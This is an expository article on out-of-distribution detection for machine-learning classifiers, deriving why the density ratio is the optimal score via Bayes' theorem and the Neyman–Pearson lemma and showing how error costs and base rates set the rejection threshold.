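# The optimal test for out-of-distribution inputs: density ratios, unknown densities and the choice of threshold

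## The detection problem and its two kinds of error

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of deciding whether each input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. A model usually produces an answer even when the input comes from a different source, often with high confidence. A detector decides which inputs the model should handle and which should go to a person or another fallback.

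Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, start from a classifier for 26 common skin conditions, which make up about 80% of the cases in their tele-dermatology data. The other 20% or so belong to hundreds of rarer conditions, some of which appear only once. An ordinary 26-way classifier divides a total probability of 1 among its 26 conditions. It has no output for "none of these", so a patient with any other disease gets the name of one they don't have. Guha Roy and colleagues wanted the system to detect such cases and defer to a clinician.

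Foreign inputs can also be much more obviously out of place than an unfamiliar rash. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) mentions external-eye photographs and even chest radiographs that mistakenly enter a workflow meant for images of the retina. Valdenegro-Toro's university lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), use the field's usual terms for this contrast, "far" and "near" OOD. The chest radiograph is far OOD and easy to spot, while the unseen skin disease is near OOD and hard to spot.

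### Distributions and densities

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from some other distribution. An input's appearance can therefore be misleading. A blurry photograph of eczema from a strange angle is in-distribution if the process that produced the training data sometimes yields such photographs. A photograph of a disease absent from the training data is OOD even when it looks exactly like common eczema. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) separates outlier detection from OOD detection because an outlier is an improbable point under one distribution, whereas an OOD input comes from a different distribution and may look ordinary.

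Valdenegro-Toro's broader definition covers the rejection of any input dissimilar to the training set, which is probably closer to how most practitioners talk. But "dissimilar" needs a measure of distance, and without one we can't say which detector is best. The question becomes definite if we specify two distributions, one for in-distribution inputs and one for out-of-distribution inputs.

To write those distributions down one needs probability densities. For a die, each face has a probability. For a continuous quantity, say the diameter of a mole, the probability of any one exact value is zero, and only ranges of values have positive probability. A density is a function $p$ whose area over a range gives the probability of that range:

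$$P(a \le X \le b) = \int_a^b p(x)\,dx.$$

Suppose that mole diameters are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 centimetres. The density is then 2 per centimetre throughout that range, because the range is 0.5 wide and the total area under the density must be 1. Multiplying the density by the width of an interval gives a probability, so the probability of a diameter between 0.1 and 0.2 centimetres is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. Densities above 1 are normal, even though no interval can have a probability above 1. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, plots two such densities on an axis that runs up to 3. The value of a density also depends on the unit of measurement. Measured in millimetres, the same moles have a density of 0.2 per millimetre. A single density value is therefore not very informative by itself, but two densities at the same point and in the same units can be compared by dividing one by the other,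 which cancels the units.

An image is a long list of numbers. Guha Roy and colleagues resized their colour photographs to 448 by 448 pixels, with three values per pixel, so each photograph contains 602,112 numbers. A density over such images gives a value to every point in a space of 602,112 dimensions. Its definition is the same as for a single number, except that volume replaces area.

Write $p_{\text{in}}$ for the density of in-distribution inputs and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the density of OOD inputs. The base rate $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs among all inputs that the model meets in use. The whole stream of inputs then has the density

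$$p(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x),$$

which is also how Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set up the problem. In the dermatology data as a whole, $\pi$ is about 0.2. In the test set that Guha Roy and colleagues built from it, 937 of 2,129 cases show unseen conditions, so there $\pi$ is 0.44. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested with one OOD input to every five in-distribution ones, or about 0.17. Experimenters pick the base rate of a benchmark, and it need not resemble the base rate in any clinic.

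### Scores, thresholds and the two errors

Most detectors compute a score $s(x)$ that is higher when the input is more likely to be OOD. They reject the input if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and accept it otherwise. A common baseline uses the negative of the classifier's highest class probability, so the score is high when the classifier is unsure. The score need not be a probability or have any bounds. Some authors, including Bitterwolf and colleagues, use high values to mean in-distribution instead, and changing the sign converts between the two conventions.

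The detector can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, when it rejects an in-distribution input, and a miss, when it accepts an OOD input. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it rejects, and the miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. In the skin clinic, a false alarm wastes some of a clinician's time on a case the classifier could have handled, while a miss lets the classifier label a disease absent from its training data as one it was trained on.

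A toy example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose four in-distribution inputs have scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs have scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. A threshold of 0.4 produces one false alarm (the 0.6) and one miss (the OOD input at 0.3), so the false-alarm rate is 1/4 and the miss rate is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 removes the miss but doubles the false-alarm rate to 1/2. No threshold makes both rates zero, because the two groups of scores overlap.

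The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these options at once. For every possible threshold it plots the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of OOD inputs caught, which is 1 minus the miss rate, on the vertical axis. A detector that scores at random gives a diagonal line. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the most common summary of a detector's quality, and it has a direct meaning as a probability. Pick one OOD input and one in-distribution input at random; the AUROC is the chance that the OOD input has the higher score, with ties counted half:

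$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{out}}) > s(X_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(X_{\text{out}}) = s(X_{\text{in}})\big).$$

The toy example has 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The OOD input at 0.8 scores higher than all four in-distribution inputs, the one at 0.5 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two and ties with one. Counting the tie as half, that makes 9.5 out of 12, or an AUROC of 0.79. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that any strictly increasing transformation of a score, such as taking its logarithm, changes neither the AUROC nor the error rates that the score can reach.

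The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Papers therefore tend to also report the miss rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. This threshold is practical because finding it requires only in-distribution scores.

AUROC and the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate can give different impressions of the same detector. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested two detectors for a classifier of small everyday photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) on several sets of OOD images. On photographs of house numbers, the detector ODIN, which adjusts the confidence of an existing network, reached an AUROC of 89.9% but missed 50.9% of the house numbers at 5% false alarms.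 Lowering the threshold reduced the miss rate to 17.0% but raised the false-alarm rate to 19.6%. The other detector, SNGP, which builds a measure of distance from the training data into the network, missed only about 5% of the house numbers at 5% false alarms. But on another set, Tiny ImageNet, SNGP did worse than ODIN, missing 14.1% against ODIN's 4.3%. A detector's miss rate therefore depends on the kind of OOD input it is tested on.

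### Which class is "positive"?

In the literature, these numbers mostly appear as FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate". The name has two meanings, depending on which class is treated as positive. If the in-distribution class is positive, a false positive is an accepted OOD input, and FPR95 is the miss rate at 5% false alarms. If the OOD class is positive, a false positive is a rejected in-distribution input, and FPR95 is the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

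Both usages are common. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) reports the same quantity but treats in-distribution inputs as positive, so it calls the quantity FNR@95. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also treats in-distribution inputs as positive but reports the other quantity. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two usages without explanation, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found some papers that never state which class they treat as positive.

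| Source | Positive class | Name of the metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | OOD | FPR95 | false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs |
| *No True State-of-the-Art?* | in-distribution | FNR@95 | false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs |
| *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* | in-distribution | FPR@TPR95 | miss rate at 5% false alarms |
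| Humblot-Renaux and colleagues | OOD | FNR at 95% TNR | miss rate at 5% false alarms |

Guha Roy and colleagues report an AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR95 of 61.4% for their best detector, but they introduce FPR95 without saying which class is positive. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a condition the classifier has never seen. If the known conditions are the positive class, the detector raises 40 false alarms and misses 123 of the 200. If the unseen conditions are positive, it misses only 10 but sends 491 of the other 800 patients to a clinician unnecessarily. The paper also reports a precision measure with the known conditions as positive, which weakly suggests the first reading. The AUROC is the same either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the same pairs in the right order.

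### What "Bayes-optimal" means

Which of those two outcomes is better? If a miss costs as much as a false alarm, the first is, with 163 errors against 501. If a miss costs ten times as much, the first comes to 1,270 units of cost and the second to 591. One cannot rank detectors in general without saying what the errors cost. Let $c_{\text{fa}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. A detector with false-alarm rate $F$ and miss rate $M$ then has an expected cost per input of

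$$(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{fa}}\,F + \pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,M.$$

A detector is Bayes-optimal if no other rule has a lower expected loss, given the true $p_{\text{in}}$, $p_{\text{out}}$, $\pi$ and the loss assigned to each kind of error. Bishop splits the reasoning into two stages in his 1995 paper. The first stage, inference, uses Bayes' theorem to turn the densities and base rates into the probability that a given input belongs to each class. The second, decision, weights those probabilities by the loss from each mistake. His example is tumour screening, where mistaking a tumour for healthy tissue may kill the patient and the opposite mistake leads to some unnecessary tests.

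Bayes-optimality is different from Bayesian inference about a model, in which one puts a probability distribution over a neural network's weights and updates it on the training data. Some OOD detectors use this kind of inference, and Valdenegro-Toro recommends trying a model's uncertainty about its own predictions first. But a detector can be Bayes-optimal without a distribution over weights, and using Bayesian inference can still leave it far from optimal.

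Even the optimal test makes some errors where the two densities overlap, because inputs there could have come from either source. The test also requires knowing the distributions. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who use the optimal test as a standard for comparing training methods, warn that convergence to the Bayes-optimal solution can be infinitely slow.

The idea of treating the problem as a choice between two distributions goes back at least to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. His application was the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines, and his worry was that a network in routine use would meet inputs unlike its training data and give unreliable outputs. The obvious approach is to ask how improbable an input is under $p_{\text{in}}$. As Zhang and Wischik recount, Bishop pointed out that one can instead ask which of two distributions, $p_{\text{in}}$ or $p_{\text{out}}$,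 the input came from, and he suggested a constant for the unknown $p_{\text{out}}$. Put this way, the problem has a natural score, the density ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)},$$

which is high where OOD inputs are relatively common and which, when both densities are known, no other score can beat.

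## Why the density ratio is the best possible score

Two arguments show that no score is better than $r(x)$. The first uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an input is OOD, which requires the base rate $\pi$. The second uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the errors of statistical tests, and doesn't need $\pi$.

### The probability that an input is OOD

At any point $x$, OOD inputs contribute $\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the density of the whole stream and in-distribution inputs contribute $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an input at $x$ is OOD is the OOD contribution divided by the total. Dividing top and bottom by $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ then leaves only the ratio:

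$$P(\text{OOD}\mid x) = \frac{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{\pi\,r(x)}{\pi\,r(x) + 1 - \pi}.$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $r$ is $\pi(1-\pi)/(\pi r + 1 - \pi)^2$, which is positive for any base rate strictly between 0 and 1, so a higher ratio always means a higher probability of being OOD. This is easier to see from the odds that $x$ is OOD, which are $\pi/(1-\pi)$ times $r(x)$. If one input in five is OOD, the odds before looking at the input are 1 to 4, and a ratio of 4 makes them even.

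Suppose we want as few errors as possible in total. At a given $x$, accepting is wrong with probability $P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$ and rejecting is wrong with probability $1 - P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$, so the detector should reject when $P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$ exceeds one half. Because that probability rises with $r$, this is the same as rejecting when $r$ exceeds some threshold. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the threshold changes but the score is still $r$.

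Here is an example with densities simple enough to compute by hand. Each input is a single number. In-distribution inputs follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or $N(0,1)$ for short. OOD inputs follow $N(3,1)$, the same curve moved three units to the right. The constants in the two densities cancel, which gives

$$r(x) = \frac{e^{-(x-3)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}} = e^{3x-4.5}.$$

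The two curves cross at $x = 1.5$, where the ratio is 1.

| $x$ | $r(x)$ | $P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$ if $\pi = 0.5$ | if $\pi = 0.2$ | if $\pi = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 18% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 82% | 53% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 90 | 99% | 96% | 48% |
| 4 | 1,808 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95% |

An input at 3 is at the centre of the OOD distribution, but if only one input in a hundred is OOD, it is still slightly more likely to be in-distribution. The base rate strongly affects what we should conclude about a given input, but it doesn't affect the order of the inputs, since every column rises from top to bottom.

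### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

A developer may not know the base rate. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, posed a problem that doesn't require it. They doubted that a test based on probability could show whether any particular hypothesis was true, and looked instead for a "rule of behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. For a detector, such a rule is a rejection region $R$, the set of inputs that the detector rejects. Neyman and Pearson fixed the false-alarm rate and asked which region has the lowest miss rate.

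One can think of the false-alarm rate as a budget. Suppose there are only three kinds of input:

| Kind | Share of in-distribution inputs | Share of OOD inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| B | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 0.25 |

For each percentage point of false alarms, rejecting inputs of kind A catches ten percentage points of OOD inputs, compared with two for kind B and a quarter of a point for kind C. If the limit on false alarms is 20%, the best plan is to reject A and B, which catches 80% of OOD inputs. Rejecting a random quarter of kind C would cause the same 20% of false alarms but catch only 5% of OOD inputs. The density ratio is the share of OOD inputs caught per unit of false alarms, so the detector should reject inputs with the highest ratios first.

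The lemma extends this to any pair of densities. Let $R_k$ be the region where $r(x) > k$, for some positive number $k$, and let $F_k$ and $M_k$ be its false-alarm and miss rates. Let $R$ be any other rejection region, with rates $F$ and $M$. If $F \le F_k$, then $M \ge M_k$, so no test with the same or a lower false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

There is a short proof in a set of university lecture notes, LSU's *Hypothesis Testing IV* (2010). Write $1_R(x)$ for the function that equals 1 inside $R$ and 0 outside it, and consider the product

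$$\big(1_{R_k}(x) - 1_R(x)\big)\,\big(p_{\text{out}}(x) - k\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\big).$$

Inside $R_k$ the second factor is positive and the first is 0 or 1. Outside $R_k$ the second factor is zero or negative and the first is 0 or −1. The product is therefore never negative, and neither is its integral over all inputs. Integrating $1_R\,p_{\text{in}}$ gives the share of in-distribution inputs that $R$ rejects, which is $F$. Integrating $1_R\,p_{\text{out}}$ gives the share of OOD inputs that it catches, which is $1 - M$. Putting the pieces together,

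$$M - M_k \;\ge\; k\,(F_k - F).$$

If $F \le F_k$, the right-hand side is zero or more, so $M \ge M_k$. ∎

Neyman and Pearson's own argument is perhaps more intuitive. If another region has the same false-alarm rate as $R_k$, the parts of the two regions outside their overlap contain equal shares of the in-distribution inputs. The density ratio is above $k$ throughout $R_k$'s part and at most $k$ throughout the other region's part, so replacing the first part with the second cannot catch more OOD inputs.

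Neither proof depends on the number of dimensions, the shapes of the densities or how the rival region $R$ was chosen, so both hold even if $R$ comes from a large neural network. LSU also proves that $R_k$ is the only test with its two error rates, up to differences on a set of inputs that has probability zero under both distributions.

A score that differs only slightly from the density ratio can miss more out-of-distribution inputs. Neyman and Pearson worked out an example in which each input consists of five measurements with a known mean, and the test must decide whether their standard deviation is normal or twice as large. The density ratio rises with the average squared distance from the known mean. The ordinary sample variance is almost the same, but it uses distances from the average of the five measurements instead. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the density ratio misses 42% of the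 cases with doubled spread, while the sample variance misses 49%. Neyman and Pearson thought statisticians had probably often used the variance in such cases.

A photograph made of 602,112 numbers can be reduced to its density ratio $r(x)$ without losing any information about which source it came from. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Binary hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that the density ratio is one. For example, $p_{\text{out}}$ is four times $p_{\text{in}}$ at every photograph with a ratio of exactly 4. Within this group, the in-distribution and OOD photographs therefore follow the same distribution, so no further inspection can separate them.

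### Why only the ranking matters

The lemma holds for every $k$, so it covers the whole ROC curve. At each false-alarm rate, thresholding $r$ catches at least as large a share of OOD inputs as thresholding any other score. The density ratio's ROC curve therefore lies on or above every other score's curve, which gives it the highest possible AUROC. The density ratio also minimises both quantities called FPR95, the miss rate at 5% false alarms and the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

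When many inputs have exactly the same ratio, there may be no threshold that gives the desired false-alarm rate. In the example with three kinds of input, no threshold gives a rate of 10%, because rejecting only A gives 5% and rejecting both A and B gives 20%. MIT OpenCourseWare's version of the lemma solves this by rejecting tied inputs at random. Rejecting all of A and a random third of B gives exactly 10% false alarms and catches 60% of OOD inputs. On the ROC curve, random rejection fills in the straight line between the points for two neighbouring thresholds, and counting ties as half gives the area under that line.

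Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, any strictly increasing function of $r$ has the same AUROC as $r$. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove the converse, that if two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions, one must be a strictly increasing function of the other. Their proof puts all in-distribution inputs at one point and all OOD inputs at another. The AUROC is then 1, ½ or 0, depending on which point scores higher or whether they tie. Two scores that have the same AUROC in all such cases must therefore order every pair of points the same way.

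Several scores are therefore optimal, including the ratio, its logarithm and the probability $P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) derive this from the same formula for the probability in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The probability is an optimal score for any assumed base rate strictly between 0 and 1, so a developer who wrongly assumes that half of all inputs are OOD gets the wrong probabilities but still ranks the inputs optimally. In the Gaussian example the logarithm of the ratio is $3x - 4.5$, which rises with $x$, so the raw input $x$ is itself an optimal score.

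### How bad the best detector can be

With OOD inputs from $N(3,1)$, a threshold of 1 on the ratio means rejecting every input above 1.5. An in-distribution input exceeds 1.5 with probability 6.7%, and by symmetry an OOD input falls below it with the same probability. The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input is larger than a random in-distribution input. Their difference is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(3/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.983$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

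Now move the OOD distribution closer, to $N(1,1)$. The ratio becomes $e^{x-0.5}$ and the curves cross at 0.5.

| OOD distribution | Each error at threshold 1 | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(3,1)$ | 6.7% | 0.983 | 8.8% |
| $N(1,1)$ | 31% | 0.760 | 74% |

The detector in the lower row is optimal, yet it misses three quarters of OOD inputs at the usual setting. More training data or a larger network could not improve it, because the calculation already uses the exact densities. A poor benchmark result might therefore come from a bad detector or from two distributions that overlap, and we can't determine which from the AUROC alone.

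The overlap has a standard measure. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same region:

$$\text{TV} = \max_R \big[P_{\text{out}}(R) - P_{\text{in}}(R)\big].$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For a detector with rejection region $R$, the false-alarm rate is $P_{\text{in}}(R)$ and the miss rate is $1 - P_{\text{out}}(R)$, so the two add up to 1 minus the difference in brackets. The smallest possible sum is therefore

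$$\min\,(F + M) = 1 - \text{TV},$$

and the detector reaches it by rejecting every input at which $p_{\text{out}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{in}}$, which is a threshold of 1 on the ratio. For $N(3,1)$ the distance is 0.866, which leaves a floor of 0.134, or 6.7% twice. For $N(1,1)$ it is 0.383 and the floor is 0.617.

This floor is at the centre of a dispute about whether software can recognise AI-generated content. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era* (2025), which is about telling generated images from real ones, cites it as Le Cam's lemma and recounts how other researchers turned it into a limit on AUROC. At any threshold, the share caught can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. The area under that ceiling gives

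$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}^2.$$

If generated content becomes indistinguishable from real content, TV goes to 0 and no detector does better than chance. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the right-hand side as the AUROC that the best detector achieves, but in general it is only an upper limit. For $N(1,1)$, the formula gives 0.810, while the best detector reaches 0.760.

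### Where one density is zero

The ratio is 0 or infinite where only one of the two densities is zero. In the earlier example, mole diameters are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 centimetres. Suppose that OOD moles are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9 centimetres. Below 0.4 the OOD density is zero, so the ratio is 0 and the detector should accept. Above 0.5 the in-distribution density is zero, so the ratio is infinite, the probability of being OOD is 1, and the detector can reject without risking a false alarm. Between 0.4 and 0.5 both densities are 2 per centimetre, so the ratio is 1.

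The two groups are hard to separate only in that narrow overlap, which contains 20% of each. TV is therefore 0.8, and the false-alarm and miss rates add up to at least 0.2. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, for example, the detector can reject any quarter of the moles in the overlap, and it then misses 15% of OOD moles. The AUROC is 0.98, which equals the limit from the formula above, so that limit cannot be lowered in general.

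A 2-centimetre mole has density zero under both distributions, so its ratio is 0 divided by 0. This doesn't affect the lemma, because such a mole has probability zero and no decision about it changes either error rate. In practice, encountering one is a sign that the assumed distributions are incomplete. Bitterwolf and colleagues want a detector to work for any possible input, so they recommend training with an OOD distribution whose density is positive everywhere.

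### What the proof assumes

The result is a theorem, so any disagreement has to be about its premises. It assumes that the two distributions are fixed and known, that the detector judges one input at a time, and that only the false-alarm rate and the miss rate matter.

We don't always need to know $p_{\text{out}}$ exactly to rank inputs optimally. In the Gaussian example, ranking by $x$ is optimal against $N(3,1)$, $N(1,1)$ and any other normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean above 0. Neyman and Pearson showed this for tests of a mean. They also showed that no single rejection region is best if the alternative mean may lie on either side of 0. A detector that rejects everything above 1.645 has a false-alarm rate of 5% and catches 91% of inputs from $N(3,1)$, but it catches only about two in a million from $N(-3,1)$. The lemma covers one distribution against one other, so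 it doesn't supply a best test against a whole set of alternatives.

The distributions must also stay fixed. If the OOD source drifts from $N(3,1)$ to $N(1,1)$, the ranking remains optimal, but the miss rate of the same detector rises from 8.8% to 74%. Its false-alarm rate stays at 5%, so monitoring only in-distribution inputs would not reveal the change.

Judging inputs together can beat the best test on single inputs. In LSU's example, a shopper wants jumbo shrimp, which average 1.33 ounces, but the unmarked packages may contain smaller ones, which average 1 ounce. The standard deviation is a quarter of an ounce. Weighing one shrimp and comparing it with the midpoint gives an error rate of 25% in each direction. Comparing the average weight of four shrimp with the same midpoint cuts each error rate to 9%. Similarly, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* uses a counting argument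 to show that the total variation distance grows with the number of samples. If the distance is 0.1 for a single sample, it is at least 0.98 for a batch of 1,000.

This works only if the samples are independent and all come from the same source, as the shrimp in a package do. A batch of images from a broken camera might meet this condition, but a queue of unrelated patients would not. The lemma still applies to any batch if we treat the whole batch as one input and use its density ratio, so what counts as one input is a choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the lemma separately to each pixel of an image, using a vector of features that a network computes for that pixel. The resulting test is the best one for judging a pixel from its own features. A detector that looked at neighbouring pixels jointly, or used information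 that the features had lost, could do better.

Neyman and Pearson compared tests purely by how often they fail, on the grounds that if an error is unavoidable "it does not matter on which sample we make it". As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, the density ratio is the best score whether one caps the false-alarm rate or weighs the two errors against each other. But the ratio does not depend on the classifier's labels or mistakes. Neyman and Pearson noted an exception to their premise in a footnote. If someone will use the accepted samples for a further purpose and discard the rest, some samples may be worth more than others, and the problem is no longer just one of telling two hypotheses apart. A detector that guards a classifier may well be in this position, because the classifier will misclassify some of the inputs the detector accepts.

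## How error costs and base rates set the threshold

A detector that ranks inputs by the density ratio $r(x)$ still needs a threshold above which it rejects them. The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common OOD inputs are.

### The cost formula

Take a single input at $x$. Rejecting it is a mistake only if it is in-distribution, so the expected cost of rejecting is $c_{\text{fa}}\,P(\text{in}\mid x)$. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is OOD, so the expected cost of accepting is $c_{\text{miss}}\,P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$. The detector should reject when accepting would cost more. By Bayes' theorem the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the condition is

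$$\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,p_{\text{out}}(x) > (1-\pi)\,c_{\text{fa}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x).$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule:

$$\text{reject when}\quad r(x) > \frac{c_{\text{fa}}\,(1-\pi)}{c_{\text{miss}}\,\pi}.$$

The threshold on the density ratio rises as OOD inputs become rarer and falls as the cost of a miss increases. Equivalently, the rule rejects $x$ when $P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$ exceeds $c_{\text{fa}}/(c_{\text{fa}}+c_{\text{miss}})$, where $c_{\text{fa}}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a miss. This probability threshold doesn't depend on the base rate because $P(\text{OOD}\mid x)$ already includes it.

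Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD in the running example, where in-distribution inputs follow $N(0,1)$, OOD inputs follow $N(3,1)$ and $r(x) = e^{3x-4.5}$. The threshold on $r$ is then 99 divided by the number of false alarms that one miss is worth. Costs in the table are in units of one false alarm.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold on $r$ | Reject above $x$ = | False alarms | Misses | Cost per 1,000 inputs | Cost at 5% false alarms | Cost with no detector |
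|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3.03 | 0.12% | 51% | 6 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 2.03 | 2.1% | 16.7% | 54 | 67 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 346 | 926 | 10,000 |

In the middle row, the detector rejects about 29 inputs in 1,000, of which 21 are in-distribution and 8 are OOD, and it misses about 2 OOD inputs. An input exactly at the threshold has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%, of being OOD, so the detector rejects some inputs that are about 95% likely to be in-distribution. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can rationally decline a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

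Each cost in the formula is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one. Suppose a clinician's review costs 1 whatever the patient has, and a wrong label on an unfamiliar disease costs 21. Rejecting an OOD input still costs 1 for the review, so the cost of a miss is 21 − 1 = 20. Elkan warns that people who write down costs separately often measure them from different baselines.

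The cost of a miss may also vary between inputs. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank that approves a transaction loses the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. Refusing the transaction gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 transaction if the probability of fraud is above 15%, but a $5,000 one if it is above 2.3%. A single threshold on $r$ is optimal only if the average cost of a miss is the same at every $x$, which may well not be true in medicine. Of the 937 cases of unseen skin conditions in the test set of Guha Roy and colleagues, dermatologists put 64 in the high-risk category, for conditions that can kill or cause permanent harm if untreated, and 577 in the low-risk one.

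### What the 5% convention assumes

Most benchmarks set the threshold at 5% false alarms, whatever the application. *Fine-grained TLS services classification with reject option* (2022), a paper on internet traffic, calls this "the typical setting". But *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced the field's usual baseline score, had already noted that the threshold depends on the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

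We can use the cost formula to work backwards from the conventional threshold to the relative error costs it implies. In the running example, 5% false alarms means rejecting above $x = 1.645$, where the ratio is 1.54. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold is optimal only if a miss costs 64 times as much as a false alarm. The implied cost ratio falls to 2.6 at a base rate of 20% and to 0.65 at 50%, so on a balanced benchmark the convention is optimal only if a false alarm is the worse error. Few people who use the convention probably intend these cost ratios. If the two errors cost the same and 1% of inputs are OOD, the conventional detector costs five times as much as having no detector, even though it uses the best possible score.

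For some applications 5% is far too low a limit. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) note in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that thresholds chosen this way miss between 60% and 96% of OOD inputs on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. Their example is a classifier of brain scans, for which they consider a miss far worse than a false alarm. In physics 5% can be too high, because physicists want strong evidence before they announce an anomaly. The *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (2026), a cosmology competition, scores detectors by the share of OOD samples they catch at 100 false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%, spaced so that the lowest rates count most. In the running example, lowering the limit from 5% to 0.1% would raise the miss rate from 8.8% to 54%.

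A fixed false-alarm rate is useful in research because it lets people compare detectors at the same setting, but it causes problems when a developer copies that setting into a product.

### When the costs or the base rate are unknown

Developers can rarely quantify both error costs, and $\pi$ is often a guess. There are several ways to choose a threshold without these values.

The simplest way to set the threshold is to cap the false-alarm rate at a level that users will tolerate, as in the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This requires neither the base rate $\pi$ nor the costs, although choosing the cap is a judgment about costs. One can also cap the miss rate. In the running example, capping misses at 5% means rejecting everything above 1.355, which gives a false-alarm rate of 8.8%.

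Another approach is to set the threshold by how many inputs people can review. If they can review 30 in every 1,000, the detector sends them the 30 with the highest scores. At a base rate of 1%, this gives a threshold of $x = 2.02$ and a miss rate of 16%, which is close to the optimum for a miss that costs 20. But with a fixed capacity, the threshold moves in the wrong direction when the base rate changes. If the base rate rises to 5%, more inputs have high scores, so the threshold has to rise to 2.85 and the detector misses 44% of OOD inputs, whereas the cost formula would lower the threshold to 1.48.

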